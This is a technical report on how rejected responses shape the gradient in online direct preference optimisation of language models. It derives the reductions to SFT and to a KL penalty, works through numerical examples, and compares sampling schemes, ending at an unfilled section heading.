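# The role of rejected samples in online preference optimisation of language models

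## Chosen and rejected responses, and how DPO uses them

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has judged better. The preferred response is called the chosen response, and the other is the rejected response. Training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO originally used a fixed set of pairs. In its online variants, the model being trained generates some or all of the responses anew at every step. This takes a lot of computation, and it is not obvious how much training benefits from generating the rejected responses.

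### Policies, fine-tuning and preference pairs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π_θ(y | x), is the product of its tokens' probabilities, where θ stands for the model's parameters. The model is therefore a policy, meaning a probability distribution over the possible responses to each prompt. Whole responses have very small probabilities, so in practice people work with logarithms. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a log-probability of about −139.

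Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a set of good responses and raises their log-probability. Its loss is the negative of the mean log-probability over the training set:

L_SFT(θ) = −E[ log π_θ(y | x) ]

The gradient of log π_θ(y | x) with respect to the parameters is called the score of the response. It is the direction that raises the response's log-probability fastest, so an SFT step moves the parameters along the average score of the training responses. Some other responses must become less likely, because the probabilities sum to one, but neither the loss nor the training data specifies which.

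Preference pairs supply that missing half. Rafailov and colleagues point out that they are also often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. An annotator who could not write a good summary may still be able to pick the better of two. The usual statistical model of such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. This probability is 1/2 when the rewards are equal and approaches 1 as the reward for y₁ increases relative to that for y₂.

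Before DPO, the standard way to use the pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons. They then train the policy to produce responses with a high reward, minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model π_ref, which is a frozen copy of the model, normally as SFT left it. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

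D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = E[ log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) ], with y sampled from π_θ

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. If the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4, or about 0.19. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

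### The DPO loss

DPO reaches the same objective without a reward model. The derivation starts from a known result: the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty is

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum over every possible response needed to make the probabilities add up to one, and it cannot be computed in practice. Solving the equation for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. The probability of a preference can then be written using only the policy and the reference model. DPO fits the policy to the observed preferences by maximum likelihood.

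Write f(y) = log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) for the log-ratio of a response, which measures how far training has moved its log-probability from the starting point. Write Δ = f(y_w) − f(y_l) for the margin between the chosen response y_w and the rejected response y_l. The DPO loss is then

L_DPO(θ) = −E[ log σ(βΔ) ]

The DPO loss has no explicit KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the constraint enters implicitly, through the reference model in the log-ratios. The loss uses four log-probabilities per pair, one for each response under each of the two models, and Lambert writes it in four lines of code in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF. He also notes that if the responses are known in advance, one can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, store them and unload the reference model, which roughly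 halves peak memory. A run that samples its rejected responses during training cannot compute their log-probabilities in advance, since the reference model has to score each new response as it arrives.

### The gradient, and one pair worked through

The derivative of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u). Put u = βΔ, and remember that the reference model is frozen, so that its log-probabilities contribute nothing to the gradient. The result is

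∇L_DPO = −β E[ σ(−βΔ) · ( ∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x) ) ]

Each pair therefore pushes the parameters along the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The factor σ(−βΔ) is the pair weight. It is one half when the margin is zero, falls towards zero as the margin grows, and rises towards one when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without this weight could make the model degenerate. The coefficient β appears both in front of the gradient and inside the weight, so changing it alters both the gradient's overall scale and how the weight depends on the margin.

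For example, with β = 0.1, a common setting, training might move the chosen response's log-ratio to +3 and the rejected one's to −5. The chosen response is then about 20 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected one about 150 times less probable. The margin Δ is 8, so βΔ is 0.8. The pair weight is σ(−0.8), about 0.31, and the loss is −log σ(0.8), about 0.37. At the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical, every pair has weight 0.5 and loss 0.69. The table compares this pair with a few others at the same β.

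| Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin Δ | βΔ | Pair weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| +3 | −5 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| −1 | −9 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| −5 | +3 | −8 | −0.8 | 0.69 | 1.17 |
| +15 | −25 | 40 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

At this β, a pair with a margin of 8 still has more than 60 per cent of its initial weight in the gradient. The weight falls close to zero only at a margin of about 40. Because the loss depends only on the margin, a pair with log-ratios of −1 (chosen) and −9 (rejected) has the same loss and weight as the worked example, even though its chosen response has become less likely than it was at the start.

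### Why the model's own samples cancel on average

One fact about scores decides much of what a sampled rejected response can do. Over responses sampled from the policy itself, the mean score is zero. The proof takes two lines:

Σ_y π_θ(y | x) = 1, so Σ_y ∇π_θ(y | x) = 0.

Since ∇π_θ = π_θ ∇log π_θ, it follows that Σ_y π_θ(y | x) ∇log π_θ(y | x) = E[ ∇log π_θ(y | x) ] = 0.

For example, suppose a model has two possible responses, A and B, and a single parameter θ sets the probability of A to σ(θ), which is currently 0.9. The score of A is then 0.1 and the score of B is −0.9. The average score over samples is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, because B's score is nine times as large in magnitude but B is sampled one-ninth as often.

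OpenAI's *Part 3*, the policy-optimisation chapter of its reinforcement learning teaching material, calls this the expected grad-log-prob lemma. Reinforcement learning relies on it constantly, because adding or removing a multiple of the score does not change the average update as long as the multiplier does not depend on the sampled action. Such terms still have variance, so they add noise in a finite batch.

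For DPO, the lemma implies that the rejected half of the gradient would average to zero if every pair had the same weight and the rejected responses were plain samples from the current policy. Neither condition is guaranteed. The pair weight depends on the rejected response through its log-ratio, so the cancellation is incomplete, to a degree that depends on how far the weights have spread from one half. The lemma also requires samples from the exact current policy. This excludes responses from another model and, strictly speaking, responses sampled at a temperature other than 1, since temperature (a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities during generation) changes the distribution.

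### Where the two responses come from

In the original DPO recipe, developers sample pairs of responses from the SFT model, have people label them, and train on the stored result. When the pairs come from another model, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune on the chosen responses and use the resulting model as the reference, to bring the reference closer to the data. Many runs now use stored pairs with no such connection to the model being trained. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, took chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B and rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B.

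As training proceeds, stored responses can differ more and more from what the current policy would write. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, distinguish a gap that exists from the start, when a different model wrote the responses, from one that grows as the policy changes. Sampling a response from the current policy during training closes both gaps for that response. The schemes differ in which responses in each pair they sample this way, and how often.

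| Scheme | Chosen response | Rejected response | What settles the label | Is the rejected response a plain sample from the current policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored pairs (offline DPO) | stored in advance | stored in advance | annotators, before training | no |
| Fixed-chosen online DPO | stored in advance | sampled from the policy at each step | assumption: the stored response wins | yes |
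| Rejected renewed once per round | stored in advance | sampled from the policy at the start of each round | assumption: the stored response wins | only at the first step of a round |
| Two-sample online DPO | sampled from the policy at each step | sampled from the policy at each step | a judge, during training | no: it is the loser of two samples |

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai et al., 2025) defines fixed-chosen online DPO. Human annotators or a stronger model write the chosen responses beforehand, and the current policy then generates a rejected response to each prompt, independently of the chosen one. This saves the expense of a judge but assumes that the chosen response is always better. The assumption is probably harmless early in training, when the stored responses are clearly better. Later, the policy may write a response that is as good as the stored one or better, and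 the scheme will still treat it as rejected.

Guo and colleagues give the standard form of two-sample online DPO. At each step the policy writes two responses to a prompt, a second language model picks the better one, and the pair goes into the DPO loss for a single update. In their experiments the policy was PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, and the judge was the larger PaLM 2-L. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged the judge's scores, because such judges tend to favour a response for its position. They sampled at temperature 0.9, so even here the responses were only approximately on-policy, meaning sampled from the policy as it stands at that training step. The judge's selection matters more than the temperature, because each response is an ordinary sample with a mean score of zero until the judge chooses between them, and the lemma no longer applies to the rejected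 response once it has been picked out as the one ranked lower.

The gradient does not pass through the sampling step in any of these schemes. The optimiser treats the responses as fixed data and differentiates only the log-probabilities in the loss. Guo and colleagues describe this as a stop-gradient on both the sampling and the judging. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, do the same in the online version of IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, uses separate symbols for the policy that generates the pairs and the policy that the loss trains.

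The choice has consequences, because the parameters affect an online loss in two ways. They set the log-probabilities inside the loss ℓ, and they also determine which responses turn up. For a single sampled response y, the full gradient of the expected loss would be

∇E[ ℓ(y, θ) ] = E[ ∇ℓ(y, θ) ] + E[ ℓ(y, θ) ∇log π_θ(y | x) ]

Online DPO keeps the first term and omits the second. The second term would also shift probability towards responses that give a low loss, and a rejected response gives a low loss when it is already easy to tell from the chosen one. Ordinary code omits this term by default, because generation returns a list of token numbers and gradients cannot flow through them. The omission also makes the loss curve harder to read. OpenAI warns that a falling loss in policy-gradient methods is not evidence of improvement, because the data change along with the parameters, and online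 DPO calls for similar caution. A loss of 0.37 on freshly sampled pairs is not comparable to a loss of 0.37 on stored pairs.

Using rejected responses makes online DPO take more compute than SFT on the chosen responses, which needs only one model and one response per prompt. Fixed-chosen online DPO adds a generation for every prompt at every step and a reference model to score it. The two-sample scheme adds a second generation and a judge. Pan and colleagues argue that the fixed-chosen result is close to SFT anyway, so before generating rejected responses, a practitioner has reason to ask what would be lost without them.

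## Checking whether a run with fixed chosen responses reduces to SFT

In fixed-chosen online DPO, the expected gradient splits exactly into a part that trains on the chosen responses and a part that comes from the rejected samples. Write s(y) for the score of a response and w for the pair weight. For a single prompt, the DPO gradient is then

∇L_DPO = −β E[ w · s(y_w) ] + β E[ w · s(y_l) ]

Now hold y_w fixed and average over the rejected samples, which the policy writes independently of it. The covariance of w and s(y_l) is E[ w · s(y_l) ] − E[w] · E[ s(y_l) ], and the mean score of the policy's own samples is zero, so the subtracted product disappears:

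E[ w · s(y_l) ] = Cov( w, s(y_l) )

The rejected samples therefore contribute β times the covariance between the pair weight and the score, averaged over chosen responses and prompts. If w̄(y_w) denotes the mean weight of a chosen response over the rejected samples it might meet, the whole gradient is

∇L_DPO = −β E[ w̄(y_w) · s(y_w) ] + β E[ Cov( w, s(y_l) ) ]

The first term is SFT with a separate weight for each chosen response. The second term is zero whenever the weight does not depend on which rejected response the policy writes. This holds for any value of the weight, not only its starting value of one half. If every possible rejected response to a prompt gave a pair weight of 0.05, the second term would still be zero, and the chosen response would count for a tenth of what it did at the start.

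### Why the first step is exactly an SFT step

At the first step every pair weight is one half, so the covariance is zero and

∇L_DPO = (β/2) ∇L_SFT

This holds for β = 0.01 and for β = 10 alike, with no approximation. The coefficient only scales the gradient.

*Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022), a review of methods that train a model to tell data from other samples, describes a setting in which a model's own samples are essential. An energy-based model gives each outcome an unnormalised score, and turning scores into probabilities requires a sum over all outcomes that is usually infeasible to compute. The gradient of the log-likelihood contains a term for that sum, and averaging over the model's own samples is one way to estimate it. A language model normalises its probabilities at every token, so s(y_w) already includes this term and no extra samples are needed to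 estimate it.

The result is older than DPO. In *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models*, Goodfellow (2014) studied noise-contrastive estimation, which fits a model by using it to classify examples as real data or as noise from a generator. He proved that if the generator is a copy of the model, updated after every step, the expected gradient of the noise-contrastive objective is half the gradient of the log-likelihood. As in online DPO, the derivative of the objective ignores the dependence of the samples on the parameters.

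The classifier in that scheme compares the model with the same copy that generates the noise, so every step is like a first step. DPO compares the policy with a reference model that stays where training began, so the exact match with SFT is guaranteed only at the first step. Resetting the reference to the current policy before every step would preserve the match. The DPO loss would then stay at log 2, about 0.69, however much the model improved, just as Goodfellow's objective stays constant. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes an online scheme that resets the reference once per round. With fixed chosen responses and fresh rejected ones, this reset would restore the exact match at the start of each round.

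### What the rejected samples do after the first step

Once the policy has moved, the pair weight σ( β( f(y_l) − f(y_w) ) ) rises with the log-ratio of the rejected response. Suppose, to simplify, that each possible response had a parameter of its own (its logit, the quantity that the softmax turns into a probability). The rejected term would then lower a response's logit in proportion to

β · π_θ(y | x) · ( w(y) − mean of w )

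Responses whose probability has grown most relative to the reference model become less likely, and the others become more likely. This pulls the model back towards the reference model, in a direction that does not depend on the size of β.

This expression does not include the quality of the rejected response, so a mediocre answer and an excellent one with the same log-ratio get the same pair weight. This is a peculiarity of the scheme, which labels responses by their source. Pan and colleagues therefore expect little harm when the policy improves during training and the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses narrows.

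In the two-response model from the previous section, suppose the reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, the policy now gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and A is always the chosen response. The scores are 0.1 for A and −0.9 for B, and the log-ratios are 0.59 and −1.61. The margin is zero if the policy generates A as the rejected response and 2.20 if it generates B.

| β | Weight if the rejected sample is A | Weight if it is B | Push towards A from the chosen half | Push away from A by the rejected half | Net push |
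|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.445 | 0.0495 | 0.0049 | 0.0445 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 0.010 |

The pushes omit the common factor β. The rejected samples cancel a tenth of the push towards the chosen response at β = 0.1 and more than three quarters of it at β = 1. The policy is the same in both rows, so the difference comes entirely from how strongly the weight varies with the margin at each β.

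### From the covariance to a KL penalty

Theorem 4.5 of Pan and colleagues turns this pull into a familiar penalty. Their proof replaces the pair weight by its linear approximation around a zero margin:

σ(−βΔ) ≈ 1/2 − βΔ/4

The curve's expansion at zero has no quadratic term, so the first neglected term is (βΔ)³/48. Substituting the linear weight into the gradient and multiplying out gives five kinds of product.

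| Product | Its average |
|---|---|
| −(β/2) · s(y_w) | (β/2) ∇L_SFT |
| +(β/2) · s(y_l) | zero, because the mean score is zero |
| −(β²/4) · f(y_w) · s(y_l) | zero, because y_l is independent of y_w and its mean score is zero |
| +(β²/4) · f(y_l) · s(y_l) | (β²/4) ∇D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) |
| +(β²/4) · ( f(y_w) − f(y_l) ) · s(y_w) | a correction to the weight of the chosen response |

The KL gradient in the fourth row follows from the product rule. The divergence is the sum of π_θ(y | x) · f(y) over all responses. Differentiating the probabilities gives E[ f(y) · s(y) ], and differentiating the log-ratios gives E[ s(y) ], which is zero. If one sets the last row aside for the moment, the rest adds up to

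∇L_DPO ≈ (β/2) ∇( L_SFT + (β/2) · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) )

So a fixed-chosen run behaves approximately like SFT on the chosen responses with a KL penalty of strength β/2. Pan and colleagues used β = 0.1 in their runs, which gives a strength of 0.05. In the two-response model, the KL term gives a push away from A of 0.0049 at β = 0.1, which matches the exact value. At β = 1, it gives 0.049, while the exact value is 0.036.

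Given the formula, one could train directly on SFT plus a KL penalty, but the penalty's gradient is easy to get wrong. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, warn against estimating the divergence from samples and then differentiating the estimate as if it were the loss, a mistake they found in several open-source projects. With the simplest estimate, the log-ratio of a sampled response, automatic differentiation returns only the score (the gradient of the response's log-probability). The score averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise and no regularisation. DPO avoids this problem because its pair weight multiplies the score by a factor that depends on the log-ratio.

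The derivation rests on these conditions:

| Condition | What it secures | How a run can break it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy writes y_l independently of y_w, given the prompt | a zero mean score for each chosen response separately | making the rejected response by editing the chosen one |
| The samples come from the policy at that very step | a zero mean score | renewing the rejected responses once per round |
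| The samples are plain: temperature 1, no filtering or ranking | a zero mean score | sampling at a low temperature, or letting a judge pick the loser of two samples |
| The statement concerns averages over many samples | every cancellation above | any single batch |
| βΔ is small for nearly all pairs | the linear weight | long responses, or a long run |

The covariance identity needs all of these conditions except small βΔ, which only the linear expansion uses. Pan and colleagues state the approximation for small β, and note that practitioners often choose β between 0.03 and 0.1. But the approximation needs the product βΔ to be small, and a small β doesn't guarantee that, because it also penalises movement less and so may let the margins grow further before training settles.

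### The correction that does not fit into one factor

Pan and colleagues fold the last row of the expansion into the coefficient of the SFT term, which becomes 1/2 + ε_β instead of 1/2. They describe ε_β as a quantity of order β and expect it to be positive because the policy itself generates the rejected response. If so, the correction would only make the SFT step larger. The check below, which is this report's own working and not a result from their paper, gives a different result.

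Averaging f(y_l) over the policy's samples gives the KL divergence for that prompt, KL for short. The correction to the gradient is then

−(β²/4) · E[ ( KL − f(y_w) ) · s(y_w) ]

Each chosen response has its own weight, 1/2 + (β/4)(KL − f(y_w)). Suppose β = 0.1 and the KL divergence is 5 for two prompts. A chosen response with a log-ratio of 15 then has a weight of 0.25, and one with a log-ratio of 2 has a weight of 0.575, so no single factor can replace both weights. The correction shifts weight from responses the model has already learned to those it has not, which can change the direction of the step as well as its length.

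The correction and the KL term both carry the factor β²/4, so a small β does not justify neglecting the correction while keeping the KL term. Their relative size depends on the run. In the two-response model at β = 0.1, the correction is only about a ninth of the KL term, but the policy in that model has only one chosen response to learn and can change only a little.

The sign of KL − f(y_w) is also doubtful. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of samples from the policy, so it is positive, but it need not exceed the log-ratio of the chosen responses, which training raises directly. A small SFT step of size η raises their mean log-ratio in proportion to η, while the KL divergence grows only with η². Just after training starts, KL − f(y_w) is therefore negative on average, and chosen responses count for slightly less than one half.

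Later in training, the loss gives a simple test for the sign of the average linear correction to the weight. This average is −β/4 times the mean margin. The DPO loss is convex in the margin, so a mean loss below 0.69 on fresh pairs implies a positive mean margin and therefore a negative average correction. The average correction can be positive if the chosen responses lose probability during training, or if the policy drifts for some other reason without learning them.

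The main finding still holds. Rejected samples affect training only by pulling the model towards the reference model and by changing the weights of the chosen responses. But in this "SFT with a KL penalty", the weights vary between examples, so a run whose chosen responses have very uneven log-ratios can differ from plain SFT even where the linear approximation is good.

### How far the linear regime reaches

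The linear approximation is accurate up to about βΔ = 1 and then fails quickly. The table compares it with the true pair weight and converts βΔ into a shift per token, in nats (units of natural logarithms), for a 300-token response at β = 0.1.

| βΔ | True weight | Linear weight | Margin Δ at β = 0.1 | Shift per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.375 | 5 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.25 | 10 | 0.03 |
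| 2 | 0.119 | 0 | 20 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.018 | −0.5 | 40 | 0.13 |

At βΔ = 2, the linear formula gives the pair zero weight, while DPO still gives it almost a quarter of its initial weight. At βΔ = 4, the formula's weight is negative, so it would lower the probability of the chosen response and raise that of the rejected one, whereas DPO's weight is always positive.

The last column shows how easily a run can get there. A shift of 0.07 nats per token multiplies a token's probability by about 1.07, which moves a probability of 0.50 to about 0.53. If the tokens in a 300-token chosen response gain that much on average while the rejected log-ratio stays near zero, the margin is already about 20. Changes this small are hard to notice in the model's text, but they add up over the tokens, so a run on one-line answers can stay in the linear regime long after a run on essays has left it.

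Someone judging a run should therefore look at the distribution of βΔ on fresh pairs. The training code already computes βΔ for the loss. A mean of 0.5 is reassuring only if few pairs fall outside the range −1 to 1, since equal numbers of pairs at 4 and −3 would also average 0.5.

Outside the linear regime, the rejected samples still pull the policy towards the reference model, because the true weight rises with f(y_l) everywhere, but the strength of the pull no longer follows the KL formula. When the margin is large and positive for every rejected sample, all the weights are close to zero, so both halves of the gradient nearly vanish and the pair contributes almost nothing to training. Plain SFT, by contrast, keeps raising the probability of the chosen response with full weight.

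*Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) makes a similar expansion for a whole family of offline losses. Near a zero margin they all resemble a squared loss, which regularises the policy towards the reference model but differs from a KL penalty. Both are minimised when the two models coincide, but in an example with mixtures of Gaussians the squared loss had other local minima, so descending it need not reduce the divergence. The KL penalty in Theorem 4.5 therefore depends on where the rejected samples come from. The average of f(y) · s(y) is the KL gradient when y comes from the current policy, but generally not when y comes from a stored dataset.

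### Stale and altered samples

When the policy has moved on since it wrote the rejected responses, their mean score is no longer zero. Let π_old be the snapshot that wrote them. Then

E[ s(y_l) ] = −∇D_KL(π_old ‖ π_θ), with y_l sampled from π_old

When this is inserted into the DPO gradient with a weight of one half, it pushes the policy away from the snapshot with a coefficient of β/2. The pull towards the reference model has a coefficient of β²/4, so at β = 0.1 the push is 20 times as strong wherever the two divergences have gradients of the same size. The gradients are roughly the same size early in the first round of a run that renews its rejected responses once per round, because the snapshot is then the reference model. On balance, the rejected samples drive the policy further from its starting point, which is the opposite of what Theorem 4.5 describes.

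In the two-response model, suppose the stored rejected responses date from when A and B were equally likely, but the policy now gives A a probability of 0.9. At β = 0.1 the net push towards A is 0.22, five times its value with fresh samples. The push is larger because B is still the rejected response half the time, although the policy now generates it only one time in ten, so training keeps lowering B's probability.

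*Statistical applications of contrastive learning* notes the same limit for noise-contrastive estimation. Fitting the model with samples from an old model is still valid, but the steps no longer follow the likelihood gradient, even approximately. This validity depends on a classifier that compares the model with the distribution the samples came from. DPO always compares the model with the reference model, so the guarantee does not apply to a run that takes its samples from later snapshots.

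Only experiments can show how much staleness a language model tolerates, and published ones do not seem to isolate it. A few steps at a low learning rate move the policy very little, and the push starts from zero after each renewal. Several hundred steps on the same rejected responses are harder to call "online". Pan and colleagues do not report how often they renewed the rejected samples in their online run, a detail that affects how closely the run matched the theorem's assumptions.

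A low sampling temperature biases the gradient in the other direction. Pan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 to generate on-policy responses for a separate experiment on mixed data. In the two-response model, that temperature would raise the share of A among the rejected samples from 0.9 to about 0.975. At β = 0.1, the rejected half would then cancel more than three quarters of the push towards A, compared with a tenth at temperature 1. Low temperatures over-represent the responses the policy already prefers, and treating those samples as rejected pushes their probability down. If a preferred response is also a good answer, the run undoes some of what the policy learns from the chosen responses.

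A limit on response length is harmless by comparison, as long as the code scores only the tokens that the policy sampled. The mean score at each token is zero given the text before it, so cutting responses off at a fixed length keeps the average at zero. Discarding the responses that reach the limit changes the average, because it selects among the samples.

### Noise, and measuring the rejected term

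Even with perfect samples, the rejected half is zero only on average. In the two-response model with A at 0.9, the score of a sample has a standard deviation of 0.3, so the mean score of the rejected samples in a batch of 32 pairs, the size Pan and colleagues used, has a standard deviation of about 0.053. The score of the chosen response, which is the training signal, is 0.1. At the first step, the rejected responses would therefore add only noise, about half the size of the signal.

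Much of the gradient noise averages out over many small steps, but it still slows training at a given learning rate, because optimisers such as AdamW divide each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, noise included. Anyone who ignores this when comparing the run with SFT could mistake slower training for regularisation.

Drawing several rejected responses for each chosen one reduces the noise but requires more generation. Subtracting one half from the weight of the rejected score, while leaving the weight of the chosen score alone, also reduces the noise and needs no extra generation. Because of the zero-mean property, this subtraction does not change the expected gradient when the samples are fresh and plain. At the first step, it removes the rejected half of the gradient. With stale samples, it would change the expected gradient.

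*Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) derives an unbiased estimator of the KL penalty's gradient, for use when the penalty itself is wanted. The estimator uses Rao–Blackwellisation, a standard way to reduce variance by replacing part of a random quantity with its exact conditional average. Here the average is over the possible next tokens at each position, whereas plain sampling uses only the token that was drawn. DPO gets its pull towards the reference model from a single sampled response per pair, so that pull is noisy.

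Noise also makes it hard to estimate the size of the rejected term from an ordinary training batch. A practitioner can instead pause the run, take a few hundred prompts with their chosen responses, and sample perhaps 16 rejected responses for each from the current policy. Computing the pair weights w takes only forward passes. For any single parameter, the covariance between w and the score s(y_l) cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations across the rejected samples for one chosen response. If w hardly varies across those 16 samples, the rejected term is small and the run is close to a weighted form of SFT at that point. If w varies a lot, the bound doesn't show whether the rejected term is small, and the practitioner has to average w · s(y_l) over a large sample and compare the result with the chosen half of the gradient.

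## Checking what the rejected sample adds when both responses come from the model

When the chosen responses are fixed, the part of the gradient from the rejected response starts at zero and later pulls the policy back towards the reference model. In two-sample online DPO, where a judge picks the better of two samples from the policy, the rejected part starts out as large as the chosen part and points in the same direction.

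Guo and colleagues introduced the scheme as an alternative to DPO on stored human preferences, and human raters preferred the online model to the offline one. On summaries of Reddit posts, they chose the online model in 64 per cent of comparisons and the offline model in 8 per cent, with the rest tied. The split was 59 to 20 on a helpfulness task and 60 to 4 on a harmlessness task. On the summaries, the offline model's win rate against the SFT model dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while the online model's kept rising. These results do not isolate the contribution of the rejected samples, because going online changed both responses and replaced human labels with a language model's, and none of the reported runs trained on the winning responses alone.

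### Why winners and losers average to the policy

Suppose the policy writes two responses independently and the judge names one the winner and the other the loser. If someone picks one of the two at random, ignoring the verdict, the pick is an ordinary sample from the policy. It is also the winner half the time and the loser half the time. Writing π_w and π_l for the distributions of winners and losers, this means

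½ π_w(y | x) + ½ π_l(y | x) = π_θ(y | x)

The mean score over the policy's own samples is zero, so the mean scores of winners and losers must be equal and opposite:

E[ s(y_w) ] = −E[ s(y_l) ]

This holds for a biased judge and even for a random one, as long as every pair gets one winner and one loser. At the first step every pair weight is one half, and the DPO gradient becomes

∇L_DPO = −(β/2) ( E[ s(y_w) ] − E[ s(y_l) ] ) = −β E[ s(y_w) ]

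The term for the chosen response alone gives −(β/2) E[ s(y_w) ], which is β/2 times the gradient of SFT on the winners. Adding the term for the rejected response therefore doubles the gradient without changing its direction.

For example, suppose the policy gives three responses A, B and C the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the judge ranks C above B and B above A, splitting ties evenly. A wins only when both samples are A, which has probability 0.5² = 0.25. C wins whenever it is sampled, which has probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If each response has its own logit, the mean score of the winners is the winners' distribution minus the policy's.

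| Response | Policy | Winners | Losers | Push on the logit, chosen half | Push on the logit, rejected half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.21 | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.04 | +0.16 | +0.16 |

The pushes omit the common factor β/2. B rises although C is better, because B wins 65 per cent of its comparisons with the policy's own samples. In general, if P(y) is the rate at which y beats a fresh sample from the policy, y makes up 2π_θ(y | x)P(y) of the winners, and the push from each half is π_θ(y | x)(2P(y) − 1). This pushes y up if it wins more than half of these comparisons and down if it wins less than half.

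This is also the update that REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, would make with the win rate as the reward. REINFORCE multiplies each sample's score by its reward, and subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the update on average. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) similarly prove that, for pass/fail tasks, SFT on only the valid answers gives the same update direction as REINFORCE with binary rewards. Within five rounds of this kind of training on its own valid solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model more than doubled the number of planning problems it solved.

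### What a doubled gradient is worth

The doubling itself matters little, because anyone training on winners alone could double the learning rate, and optimisers such as AdamW largely remove the gradient's overall scale. The rejected sample is more useful for reducing noise. In the example, the variance of the gradient from a single pair, summed over the three logits, is 0.86 for s(y_w) − s(y_l) and 2.62 for 2s(y_w), which has the same mean. SFT on the winners would therefore need about three times as many pairs to estimate the direction equally well. The ratio is closer to two when a single pair's signal is weak compared with its noise and winners' scores are about as large as losers', which is probably common with long responses.

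Part of the saving comes from pairs in which both samples are the same response. DPO gets no gradient from these pairs, whereas SFT on the winners would still reinforce the response. Using the loser also takes little extra compute, because it has already been generated and judged and only needs to be included in the training step.

The rejected half can also remove a bias. If the samples come from a distribution other than the current policy, winners and losers together follow that distribution, and both mean scores contain the same offset. Subtracting one mean from the other removes the offset if the pair weights are equal, whereas SFT on the winners keeps it. Suppose the run samples at temperature 0.9, as Guo and colleagues did, and the judge flips a coin. In the three-response example, SFT on the winners would still raise A's logit by 0.019 times the learning rate at each such step, because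 a temperature below 1 over-represents A. Repeated steps would sharpen the policy even though the judge's choices carry no information about quality. In DPO the two halves would cancel exactly at the first step.

The symmetry fails when the pipeline selects from more than two samples. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, an anonymous submission to ICLR 2026, describes online DPO runs that drew 25 responses per prompt and used the best and the worst, ranked by a reward model. In the three-response example, the best of 25 would be C in 99.6 per cent of cases and the worst would practically always be A.

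| Response | Chosen half, best of 25 | Rejected half, worst of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| B | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| C | +0.80 | +0.20 |

Here the rejected response does change the gradient's direction. Training only on the best responses would lower B, while training on both responses in each pair leaves B almost unchanged.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also gives a tighter comparison of online and offline data than Guo and colleagues do. All runs used the DPO loss with the same hyperparameters, and the reward model was trained on the same human preferences as the offline run. GPT-4o compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, offline DPO won 49.7 per cent of comparisons and online DPO won 56.1 per cent after the same number of gradient steps. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 54.9 and 60.8 per cent. The gain could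 come from improved chosen responses, the rejected ones or both, but it is not simply due to extra training, because the number of steps was the same.

### How the two halves separate after the first step

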